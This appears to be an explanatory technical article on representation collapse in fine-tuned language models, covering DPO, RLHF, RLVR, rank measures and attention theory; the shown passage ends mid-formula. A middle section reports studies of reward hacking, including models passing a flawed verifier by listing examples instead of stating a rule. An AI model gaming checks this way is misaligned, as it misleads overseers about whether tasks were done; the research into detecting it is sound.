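# Representation collapse in fine-tuned language models, and whether it predicts overfitting or reward hacking

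## What collapse and redundancy mean in a language model

Representation collapse is the concentration of a neural network's internal activity in a small number of directions. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, represents each piece of text it processes as a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. Each vector is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and the points may spread over many of those dimensions or concentrate in a few. Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, moves the points. Some researchers hold that when fine-tuning concentrates them in fewer dimensions, the model tends to overfit its training data or to earn a high score without doing the task. The evidence conflicts, partly because researchers use "collapse" for several different changes.

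### Hidden states, weight vectors and activations

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It converts each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the vector for one token position after a given layer is called a hidden state. To predict the next token, the model takes the inner product of the last hidden state with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The larger the inner product, the more probable the token. Wu and Papyan point out in *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) that this makes prediction a kind of classification with one class per token.

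A layer consists of units, or neurons. Each unit has a weight vector, which is set during training and stays the same for every prompt. The unit takes the inner product of its weight vector with the incoming vector, often applies a simple function to the result, and outputs one number, its activation. Papers use "neuron" for either the weight vector or the activation. Anyone with the model's files can read the weight vectors directly, but getting activations requires running the model on particular text, so results based on activations may change with the choice of prompts.

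### How fine-tuning works

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers collect prompts with good responses and adjust the model's weights to make the tokens of those responses more probable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this stage as teaching format and the basis of instruction-following.

Comparing two responses is often easier than writing a good one, so the next stage uses comparisons. People see two responses to a prompt and choose one, which gives a pair of a chosen and a rejected response. A reward model, normally a language model with an extra output that gives a single number, learns to score the chosen response higher. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer the first response with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two scores and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.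 If the scores are equal, this probability is 50%, and if the first score is higher by 2, it is about 88%.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those scores to train the language model. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score, equal to a constant $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the SFT model. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

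Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the RLHF objective has a known best solution: take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale. Solving this for the reward $r$ gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The model's own probabilities can therefore stand in for the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula. For one pair, with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, let

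$$\Delta_c = \log \frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)}, \qquad \Delta_r = \log \frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives a response to the prompt, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the frozen reference model gives it. Each $\Delta$ is the change in a response's log-probability since training began. The loss depends only on the gap between the two:

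$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_c - \Delta_r)\big)$$

This loss depends only on the gap between the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities, so it can fall even when the model becomes less likely to write the response that people preferred. At the start the two models agree, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, if training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 10 and lowers that of the rejected one by 10, the gap is 20 and the loss falls to 0.13. If training instead lowers the chosen response by 10 and the rejected one by 30, the gap and the loss are the same. Lambert describes this second pattern, in which both probabilities fall, as a core issue with DPO, and *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls it likelihood displacement.

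Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program, the verifier, which compares an answer with a known solution or runs code against tests. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced it as a final stage after SFT and preference tuning. RLVR can train on the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times, while SFT makes one or two passes over its data. According to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models have also dropped the KL penalty. Both practices allow the weights to drift further.

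### Four changes that share a name

*Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the RoPO method, uses "neuron collapse" to describe a layer whose weight vectors come to point in similar directions.

Representation collapse in the strict sense is a loss of effective rank in the hidden states, where effective rank is roughly the number of directions along which they vary. Hidden states can also all point in much the same direction, even if they differ in detail. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, call the first spectral collapse and the second angular collapse. They compute the average similarity of hidden states both before and after subtracting the mean, because a shift in the mean can dominate the raw similarity.

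Finally, units can stop firing. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines a dormant unit as one whose average activation, relative to the rest of its layer, is at or below a small threshold.

These changes can occur separately, even in a layer with two inputs and two units. Each row below lists the two units' weight vectors, four inputs, and the four resulting outputs. In the last row, the units also replace negative results with zero, as units in many networks do.

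| Case | Weight vectors | Inputs | Outputs | Directions of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered weights | (1, 0.1), (1, −0.1) | (1, 10), (1, −10), (−1, 10), (−1, −10) | (2, 0), (0, 2), (0, −2), (−2, 0) | 2 |
| Low effective rank | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 1), (2, 2), (−1, −1), (−2, −2) | (1, 1), (2, 2), (−1, −1), (−2, −2) | 1 |
| Common direction | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (22, 0), (20, 2), (20, −2), (18, 0) | (22, 0), (20, 2), (20, −2), (18, 0) | 2 |
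| Silent unit | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, −1), (2, −3), (3, −1), (4, −2) | (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0), (4, 0) | 1 |

With clustered weights, the two weight vectors are only 11 degrees apart, but the outputs spread equally in both directions because the inputs vary ten times as much along the direction in which the weight vectors differ. In the low-rank case, the weight vectors are perpendicular and both units are active, but every output falls on one line. Half of these outputs point the opposite way from the other half, so they have no common direction either.

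In the common-direction case, all four outputs lie within 6 degrees of the horizontal axis. Subtracting their mean, (20, 0), leaves exactly the outputs from the clustered-weights case, with full spread. Researchers normally compute effective rank after subtracting the mean, so the result does not reflect the shared component. One research group traces a failure of text generation after DPO to a shared shift of this sort.

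The silent unit lowers the effective rank here only because the layer has two units. In a layer with 4,000 units, one could go silent and the effective rank would hardly change.

### Neural collapse and loss of diversity

Despite the similar name, "neural collapse" is nearly the opposite of "neuron collapse". In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained image classifiers of three designs on seven datasets, and kept training them long after they had stopped making errors on the training images. The last-layer activations for images of each class converged towards their class mean. Measured from their common centre, the class means approached equal lengths and the widest equal angles possible, forming a shape known as a simplex. For $C$ classes, the cosine between any two means is $-1/(C-1)$, so three means are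 120 degrees apart and form an equilateral triangle.

Accuracy on new images and robustness to adversarially altered images both improved during the same period. The means of $C$ classes in a simplex span only $C-1$ directions, so a ten-class network in full neural collapse uses nine, however wide its last layer. This very low effective rank came with better generalisation. A low effective rank therefore indicates a fault only if the task needs more directions than the network uses.

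A language model cannot reach the classifier's end state, in which the class means form a perfect simplex. For that, the number of dimensions must be at least the number of classes minus one, and a language model's classes are its tokens. Wu and Papyan trained small models on children's stories with 29,233 distinct tokens, but the models' hidden states had at most 1,024 dimensions. The other conditions for collapse fail too. Some tokens are far more common than others, developers stop training early, and the same context can have several correct continuations. In the stories, more than half of the text sequences open with "Once upon a time", and only about three-quarters of those continue with a comma. Still, the class means spread more evenly as the models grew and trained for longer, and this went with better predictions on held-out text. Some of the relationship remained when only the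 random seed varied.

Loss of diversity in outputs is also separate from representation collapse. Rafailov and colleagues use the term "mode collapse" for a model that gives almost the same response every time, and one purpose of the KL penalty is to prevent this. Mode collapse concerns the probabilities of responses, so such a model may still have hidden states that vary in many directions from one prompt to the next.

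### Redundancy and later learning

Redundancy means that several units carry the same information. In the low-rank case above, the two activations are always equal, so deleting one unit would lose no information. Clustered weight vectors are weaker evidence of redundancy. Identical weight vectors produce identical results on every input, but nearly identical ones may not, as the clustered-weights case shows. When Yang and colleagues write that neuron collapse causes "representation redundancy", they are inferring redundancy in the activations from the weights. Whether that inference holds depends on the inputs, so redundancy in the activations needs to be measured separately.

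Redundancy does no obvious harm to a task that the model already performs, but it may make the next task harder to learn. Liu and colleagues give the argument in a simplified linear form. If a new task requires the model to tell examples apart along a direction in which the hidden states barely vary, the training signal along that direction is weak. Either the weights must change a lot to create the missing variation, or the new task must use a direction that older behaviour already uses, and the two interfere. Liu and colleagues grant that this does not make all low-rank structure harmful. LoRA, a popular method that fine-tunes a model by training only small added low-rank matrices, works because many useful changes are compact.

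### Three failures that papers often merge

Overfitting to preference pairs means that the model improves on the comparisons it trained on but stays the same or gets worse on new ones. The DPO loss allows this because it doesn't reach zero at any finite gap between the preferred and rejected responses, so training can keep widening the gap on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. In *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024), a small testbed for training algorithms, DPO needed a large $\beta$ to limit overfitting on familiar kinds of puzzle, and even with the best $\beta$ it did not beat the SFT model on unfamiliar ones. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a variant, identity preference optimisation, whose loss targets a fixed gap and which avoided overfitting in a synthetic experiment.

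Over-optimisation of a learned reward model is a different problem from overfitting. In overfitting, Lambert explains, one compares the same task on old and new data. In over-optimisation, the model does get better at earning reward, but the reward is only a proxy for what people want. The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy models on those labels, then optimised a language model against the proxy's score. The gold score rose at first and later fell.

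When the language model generated $n$ responses and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed $d(a - bd)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. This curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and returns to its starting value at $d = a/b$. For reinforcement learning, the curve was $d(a - b\log d)$. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores.

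Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of preference comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once $K$ passes $\log M$, moving further from the starting model adds no achievable gain and risks over-optimisation. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the ceiling by only about 40%. The result also shows why papers treat the first two failures as one, since a proxy trained on too few comparisons is easier to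 over-optimise.

Models can exploit a flawed checker even without a learned reward. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that explains which ones go east, such as "it carries a red car". The verifier checked only whether the rule labelled each train in the example correctly, and some models passed by listing the eastbound trains one by one. To find the cause, the researchers trained two copies of one base model, one with the flawed check and the other with a check that first renamed the trains, so that a list would fail but a real rule would still pass. In the copy trained with the flawed check, a gap between its scores on the two checks opened midway through training and kept growing. In the other copy, the gap stayed near zero. It is less clear whether RLVR usually creates such behaviour. *Wrong the Same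 Way* (2026) describes two conflicting sets of findings, one in which training amplifies hacking and one in which the model inherits it from the base model.

This third failure is usually called "reward hacking", a term many authors also use for over-optimisation. Yang and colleagues use it more narrowly, to mean that DPO pushes the probability of rejected responses down much further than the preferences justify. They argue that this happens because the probability of a chosen response cannot rise above 1, so suppressing the rejected one is the easiest way to widen the gap between them, and that this leads to long, repetitive text and forgotten knowledge. This kind of reward hacking involves neither a flawed test nor a separate reward model, so evidence that geometry tracks it does not apply to a model that cheats on unit tests.

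*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the training record cannot in general reveal that last kind of hacking, even when it includes the model's parameters and gradients, because the record would look the same if every accepted response were correct. Suppose the share of responses that the verifier accepts rises from 50% to 70%, while the share of accepted responses that are wrong rises from 10% to 50%. Reward has gone up, but correct responses have fallen from 45% to 35%. Hidden states are determined by the parameters and the prompts, so the proof also covers any measure of their geometry. Such a measure could still be useful as a warning sign if researchers check it against cases where they know from another source which responses are wrong. It would also have to be compared with simpler signs, such as response length, KL divergence and scores on held-out tasks,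 to find out whether the geometry changes before these failures appear and whether it adds anything to what the outputs already show.

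## How collapse is measured, with a worked example

Most measures of representation collapse summarise how a model's hidden states spread out. To compute one, a researcher runs the model on a set of texts and saves the hidden states from one layer as a matrix, with one row per token position and one column per dimension. The researcher then uses linear algebra to turn this matrix into a list of variances, one per direction. The measures differ mainly in how they reduce that list to a single number. Two other measures, the dormant-unit score and hyperspherical energy, are not computed from these variances and describe single units and weight vectors, respectively.

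### From hidden states to a spectrum

The first step, centring, subtracts the average hidden state $\bar h$ from every row. The second computes the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(h_i-\bar h)(h_i-\bar h)^\top$$

where $h_i$ is the hidden state in row $i$ and $N$ is the number of rows. The diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ are the variances of the separate dimensions, and the other entries show how far two dimensions vary together. Rotating the axes in the right way brings all those other entries to zero. The new axes are the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, and the variance along each one is its eigenvalue, $\lambda_k$. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives its share of the variance, $p_k$. The list of eigenvalues or shares, from largest to smallest, is the spectrum.

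This example uses eight hidden states in four dimensions. Two of them lie on the first axis, at $\sqrt{28}$ and $-\sqrt{28}$ (about ±5.29), and two lie on each of the other axes, at 2 and −2. Their average is zero. The variance along the first axis is (28 + 28)/8 = 7, and along each of the others it is (4 + 4)/8 = 1. The dimensions are uncorrelated, so the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are these variances, 7, 1, 1 and 1. Their shares of the total variance are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

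Some measures use the matrix's singular values instead. For a centred matrix, these are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, so their shares are more even, at about 0.47, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.18 in this example.

### Counting the directions in use

The ordinary rank of a matrix is the number of eigenvalues above zero, which is 4 in the example. In a real model hardly any eigenvalue is exactly zero, so the rank stays at or near its maximum even when nearly all the variance lies along one direction. Researchers therefore use measures that take the size of each eigenvalue into account.

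Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the shares:

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

It equals 4 for four equal shares and 1 if a single direction holds all the variance. For the example it is 2.56.

The participation ratio squares the shares, which gives large ones more influence:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{(\sum_k \lambda_k)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_k p_k^2}$$

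In the example, the participation ratio is 1/0.52, or 1.92. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that adding a tiny eigenvalue raises the ordinary rank by one but hardly changes the participation ratio.

Stable rank is the total variance divided by the variance along the largest direction, $\sum_k \lambda_k/\lambda_1$, which equals $1/p_1$. In the example, it is 1.43. It depends only on the largest share, $p_1$, so it stays the same however the remaining variance is spread across the other directions.

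Threshold rank is the smallest number of singular values whose sum reaches 99% of the total, which is 4 in the example. *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applied it to networks that learn from rewards. Both that paper and *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL* (Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) call it "effective rank". *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) uses "threshold rank" for a different measure, the number of singular values above a fixed cutoff.

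The name RankMe also refers to two different formulas. *RankMe* (2022) introduced the measure for image models trained without labels, where it predicted how well a model's representations would work on other datasets. The original formula uses the entropy of the singular-value shares and does not centre the matrix. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) uses the name for the effective rank defined above, which centres the matrix and uses eigenvalues. In the example, the original formula gives 3.58 and the later one gives 2.56, so comparing figures from two papers requires checking which formula each used.

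The power-law exponent $\alpha$ describes how fast the spectrum falls, assuming the $k$-th eigenvalue is proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$. A larger $\alpha$ means the spectrum falls more steeply and the representations use fewer directions. Small differences in $\alpha$ can change the effective rank a great deal. With 1,000 dimensions, the effective rank is about 180 when $\alpha = 1$ and about 5 when $\alpha = 2$. Li and colleagues also note that effective rank depends on the model's width, whereas the exponent does not. With 4,000 dimensions and $\alpha$ still at 1, the effective rank rises to about 425.

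The table applies the counts to the example, to an even spectrum, and to two spectra on which the counts disagree.

| Measure | Shares 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | Four equal shares | One share of 0.5, fifty of 0.01 | Shares 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rank (99%) | 4 | 4 | 51 | 3 |
| RankMe (singular values) | 3.58 | 4 | 44.8 | 2.99 |
| Effective rank | 2.56 | 4 | 14.1 | 2.97 |
| Participation ratio | 1.92 | 4 | 3.92 | 2.94 |
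| Stable rank | 1.43 | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |

If training took a model from the fourth column to the fifth, its effective rank would fall by almost 80%, which looks like a severe collapse, but its stable rank would rise by a quarter. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) describes the same contrast between the participation ratio, which responds to dominant peaks, and effective rank, which responds to the long tail of small eigenvalues.

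The choice of measure has large effects in practice. In *SR-GRPO*, Tang and Yang (2025) tested several measures on 2,985 pairs of responses, each with one that people preferred. They predicted that the preferred response would be the one whose hidden states scored higher. With the model Qwen3-8B, this prediction was correct for 84% of pairs using stable rank, 62% using a count of the directions needed for 95% of the variance, and 54.5% using an entropy-based effective rank, where chance would give 50%. Tang and Yang then used stable rank as a training reward. Evidence that stable rank tracks quality is little evidence that effective rank does, and vice versa.

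### Anisotropy and centring

Anisotropy usually means that hidden states point in similar directions. The common measure is the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$s = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{h_i\cdot h_j}{\lVert h_i\rVert\,\lVert h_j\rVert}$$

In the example, four of the 28 pairs are exact opposites, with a cosine of −1, and the rest are perpendicular, with a cosine of 0. The average cosine is −0.14.

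Adding the same vector, (0, 20, 0, 0), to all eight states leaves every centred measure in the table unchanged, because centring removes the vector. But the average cosine similarity rises from −0.14 to 0.98. Uncentred measures also change, because the shared vector now counts as a direction of its own. RankMe in its original form falls from 3.58 to 1.95, and uncentred stable rank falls from 1.43 to 1.02.

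*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) shows that if every hidden state has the same length, this similarity equals 1 minus the ratio of the total variance to the squared length (dividing by $N-1$ rather than $N$ in the covariance). It therefore does not depend on how the variance is divided among directions. Li and colleagues, among others, also use "anisotropic" for a steep spectrum, which is a different property.

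Wang found that centring changed whether RankMe rose or fell in two of three fine-tuning runs. The runs used different random seeds and trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with 1,024-dimensional hidden states, at 15 times the normal learning rate, which clearly damaged its predictions on held-out text. The centred version of RankMe fell by 5, 7 and 16 from a starting level of about 814, which a researcher would have reported as a small collapse. The original, uncentred version rose by 14 and 10 in two of the runs and fell by less than 2 in the third. Papers rarely state whether the matrix was centred. Tang and Yang's formula for stable rank, for instance, has no centring step, so their scores depend partly on the component that a response's tokens share.

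### Units and their weight vectors

The dormant-unit score from *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* is

$$s_i = \frac{\text{average of } |a_i| \text{ over the inputs}}{\text{the same average, taken over all units in the layer}}$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$. Suppose four units have average absolute activations of 0.05, 0.95, 1 and 2. The layer's average is 1, so these are also their scores, and the first unit is dormant at a threshold of 0.1 but not at 0.025. The authors used both thresholds, as well as zero. Their text describes the scores as adding up to 1 within a layer, but their formula makes them average 1. The formula is the more sensible reading. If the scores of 1,000 units added up to 1, a typical unit would score 0.001, and nearly the whole layer would count as dormant at a threshold of 0.1.

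A low score shows that a unit's outputs are small, but a unit with large outputs can also be useless. A unit that outputs 5 on every input has a high score but carries no information about the input. Its variance is zero, so it also adds nothing to the effective rank.

Hyperspherical energy describes the weight vectors. The idea comes from a problem in physics, in which electrons on a sphere repel each other and settle as far apart as they can. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Neural Networks via Minimizing Hyperspherical Energy*, scale each weight vector to length 1 and add up a decreasing function of the distances between them. In the simplest version the function is the inverse distance:

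$$E = \sum_{i\neq j}\frac{1}{\lVert \hat w_i-\hat w_j\rVert}$$

where $\hat w_i$ is the scaled weight vector of unit $i$, and the sum counts each pair twice. Three vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, lie at a distance of $\sqrt{3}$ from one another. Their energy is $6/\sqrt{3}$, about 3.5. If the vectors instead point at 0, 10 and 20 degrees, the two neighbouring pairs are 0.174 apart and the outer pair is 0.347 apart, and the energy is about 28.7. In image classifiers, Lin and colleagues found that lower energy usually went with fewer errors on new images.

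The energy is lowest for a pair of opposite vectors, even though one is the other multiplied by −1 and the two units compute almost the same thing. A variant corrects for this by adding the negative of every weight vector to the set before computing the energy.

In a wide layer, a rise of a few percent in the energy can mean widespread clustering, and a few duplicated units would barely change it. Lin and colleagues note that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are already nearly perpendicular. For 4,096 perpendicular weight vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the energy is about 11.9 million, only about 0.01% above the lowest possible value. If training moved two of the vectors to within one degree of each other, the total would rise by about 0.001%, compared with about 5% if it gave every pair a cosine of 0.1.

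Energy also leaves out the inputs, which affect the activations. If a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$, its outputs have covariance $W\Sigma_{\text{in}}W^\top$, where $\Sigma_{\text{in}}$ is the covariance of the inputs. The two clustered weight vectors from the previous section, (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), have an energy of about 10, compared with 1.4 for a perpendicular pair. With the inputs from that section, the outputs kept an effective rank of 2. If the inputs instead vary equally along both axes, the effective rank is 1.06, so the same clustering produces a collapse.

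### What can distort a measurement

Small samples make a model look more collapsed than it is. Chun and colleagues worked out why for the participation ratio. If all the centred hidden states have the same length, the ratio is 1 divided by the average squared cosine between pairs of states. The usual calculation includes each state's pairing with itself, which always has a cosine of 1. In a sample of $N$ states, one pair in $N$ is of this kind, which gives approximately

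$$\frac{1}{\text{PR}_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{N}+\frac{1}{\text{PR}_{\text{true}}}$$

If the true dimensionality is 200, the usual estimate gives 167 from a sample of 1,000 states and 100 from a sample of 200. A researcher who measured one checkpoint on 1,000 texts and the next on 200 would therefore measure a 40% drop even if the model had not changed. Chun and colleagues correct for this by leaving out the terms that pair a state with itself. On the hidden states of Llama 3, their corrected estimate held steady as they reduced the number of sentences, while the usual one fell. Their full formula also corrects for unrecorded units, which matters in brain recordings but not in a language model.

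Li and colleagues estimate that spectral measures need about 10,000 samples, and they used 15,000 texts for their main results. Many studies use far fewer. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026), which studies the spectrum of gradients rather than hidden states, found that with 200 samples the leading 128 directions were not stable between the two halves of the sample. It therefore treats its rank estimates for those models as descriptions of the sample only. Random variation between training runs adds further uncertainty. Wang's three healthy runs differed from one another by more than the noise within each run.

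Outliers can have an even larger effect. In the middle layer of the untouched Qwen3-0.6B, Wang measured an effective rank of 1.06 out of 1,024, because a single direction held 99.5% of the variance. The model was healthy, although such a low rank would usually be read as total collapse. Such figures are known to result from "massive activations", a few extremely large values in the hidden states of a few tokens. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found that, in six pretrained models, the hidden state of the first token grows by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in the early layers. If one state in 120 is 1,000 times as long as the others, it contributes about 8,000 times as much variance as all the others together. Centring does not remove it, because the average contains only a small part of a vector that appears once per text.

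These outliers seem useful to the model. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to one layer, where the first token's hidden state suddenly grows and becomes almost identical across texts. Later tokens then attend heavily to it. Suppressing this effect completely made the models worse, but weakening it moderately made them better.

One remedy is to scale every hidden state to the same length before computing the covariance. This raised Wang's figure for the middle layer from 1.06 to 309. RankMe was less sensitive, rising from 120 to 718, because taking square roots shrinks the largest eigenvalue most. At the last layer, scaling made almost no difference (193 before and 192 after), probably because Wang read those states after the model's final normalisation step. An effective rank from a middle layer is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper says how it dealt with long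 vectors.

The effect of layer depends on which tokens are measured. Chun and colleagues used the last token of each sentence and found that the number of dimensions in Llama 3 rises towards the middle layers and then falls. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* used all the tokens and found the lowest entropy in the middle layers. The oversized first token could explain the difference, since only the second measurement includes it. Wang's figures fit this explanation, since the middle layer has a higher effective rank than the last (309 against 192) after scaling. *NerVE* (2026) analysed activations inside the layers and found that, in some models, the participation ratio differed by up to 125% between early and late tokens, a difference that pooling all positions would hide.

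Length can also affect the result when researchers measure a single response, because a matrix with 100 rows cannot have a rank above 100, however many dimensions the model has. When Tang and Yang cut their texts from 512 tokens to 128, the accuracy of stable rank fell from 84% to 63% overall and from 88% to 25% on code. Extending the texts beyond 512 tokens changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. Accuracy also varied by layer, from about chance in the early and middle layers to 70–85% on most kinds of task in the last few.

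Finally, effective rank depends on the text used to measure it. Wang used the same 256 held-out texts at every measurement, so any change in effective rank came from the model. If each checkpoint writes its own text, the effective rank also reflects changes in what it writes. A model that repeats one phrase will produce similar hidden states even if it would still represent normal text as richly as before. But fixed text can miss problems that appear only when a model continues its own writing. Running the old and new models on the same texts, including some written by each, would separate changes in the model from changes in the text.

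### Redundancy in healthy models

Healthy models have uneven spectra and similar hidden states. At the last layer, the unmodified Qwen3-0.6B has an effective rank of about 19% of its dimensions, and one direction holds 13% of the variance. In Wang's healthy runs, the average cosine similarity between hidden states was 0.39 after 1,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. Random vectors of that size would have an average similarity close to zero, and a single pair would rarely exceed 0.1. A low effective rank or a high similarity is therefore weak evidence of damage unless it is compared with the same model's value before training.

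Weight matrices can also lose much of their effective rank with little effect on loss. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) trained a 257-million-parameter language model with a penalty that pushes each weight matrix to use fewer directions. At one setting, the matrices' average effective rank was less than half that of a model trained without the penalty, while loss on held-out text was only 1.1% higher. The paper also found that effective rank predicted how far the trained matrices could be compressed, but stable rank did not. Stable rank can stay near 1 when one singular value is much larger than the others, even if many directions are active.

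To test how much models rely on their leading directions, Li and colleagues removed the 10 or 50 highest-variance directions from the hidden states of six pretrained models, then asked the models multiple-choice science questions. No model's accuracy changed by more than 1.1 percentage points. When they instead kept only the leading directions, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy fell from 97% to 31% with the top 50 and 16% with the top 10. The leading directions may duplicate information found elsewhere, or they may carry information that these questions do not test, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two. The model did need many low-variance directions, which the participation ratio and stable rank count least.

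Effective rank can also fall without any loss of variance in the smaller directions. If the largest eigenvalue in the worked example grows from 7 to 70 and the other three stay at 1, the effective rank drops from 2.56 to 1.24, but the hidden states still vary as much as before along the other three directions. Distinguishing this from a collapse in which those directions shrink requires the eigenvalues, which most papers do not print.

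## What theory predicts about rank and generalisation

Theory gives no single prediction for how training changes effective rank. Attention, the part of a transformer that mixes information between tokens, makes hidden states more similar, while skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, keep them distinct. The loss function can raise or lower effective rank, depending on the data and how long training has run. Most of the arguments describe untrained or very simple networks, so applying them to fine-tuning requires extra assumptions.

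### Attention pulls token states together

In an attention layer, each token's new vector is a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens it attends to. Averaging brings vectors closer together. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) shows how fast this happens in a network made only of attention layers. It tracks the residual, which is what remains of the hidden states after subtracting the single vector closest to all of them. One layer turns a residual of size $\rho$ into one of at most $c\rho^3$, where $c$ depends on the size of the layer's weights. If $c = 1$ and the residual starts at 0.5, it is at most 0.125 after one layer, about 0.002 after two, and less than a hundred-millionth after three.

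The cube appears because the averaging weights also depend on the differences between tokens. As the tokens become more alike, they attend to the text in nearly the same proportions, so they receive nearly the same average. The bound guarantees convergence only if the weights are small and the tokens start fairly close together, but collapse was more widespread in practice. When Dong and colleagues removed the skip connections from the language models BERT, Albert and XLNet, the token states collapsed rapidly in all three, both before and after training.

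Their proof needs every token to attend to every other token, whereas in most chat models a token attends only to itself and earlier ones. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) proves that pure attention still collapses exponentially under this restriction. Its bound allows slower collapse when tokens attend only to their neighbours or mostly to a few tokens.

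"Rank collapse" in this literature means the token representations within one text become identical, which is closer to angular collapse than to a loss of effective rank. If every token's deviation from the mean shrinks by the same factor, the average cosine similarity approaches 1 but the centred effective rank does not change. States from different texts could still stay far apart.

### Skip connections preserve rank at a price

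With skip connections, the output is a sum over paths, each of which goes through some attention layers and bypasses the others. One path bypasses them all and carries the input through unchanged. Dong and colleagues show that for infinitely many settings of the weights the residual never shrinks. Their simplest example sets the attention layers' value weights, which produce the vectors to be averaged, to zero. Each layer then adds nothing to its input, so the network preserves the full spread of the tokens simply by returning them unchanged.

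In *Transforming Rank*, Everett (2026) found a similar trade-off in feedforward blocks, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. If a block's contribution is large relative to the skip connection, rank falls with depth. If it is small, rank is preserved, but the network behaves more like a collection of shallow networks than a deep one. The original transformer normalised the sum of the two, which keeps their ratio constant and lets rank collapse. Current models usually normalise the block's input instead, so later blocks contribute relatively less and rank levels off. Everett studied untrained networks, mainly by analysing the matrix that describes how the output responds to small changes in the input. The rank of this matrix predicted which networks could learn a standard image-classification task.

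The strength of the skip connection also has to suit the initial weights. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) derives conditions on skip strength and initial weights that avoid both rank collapse and entropy collapse (attention concentrating on too few tokens).

Arangath Joseph, Zeilinger and colleagues (2024), in *Lambda-Skip Connections*, multiply the skip connection by a constant $\lambda$ and prove a minimum spread for the tokens, provided they start far enough apart. The squared spread keeps at least a fraction $a$ of its value per layer, for any

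$$a < \left(\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + m}\right)^2$$

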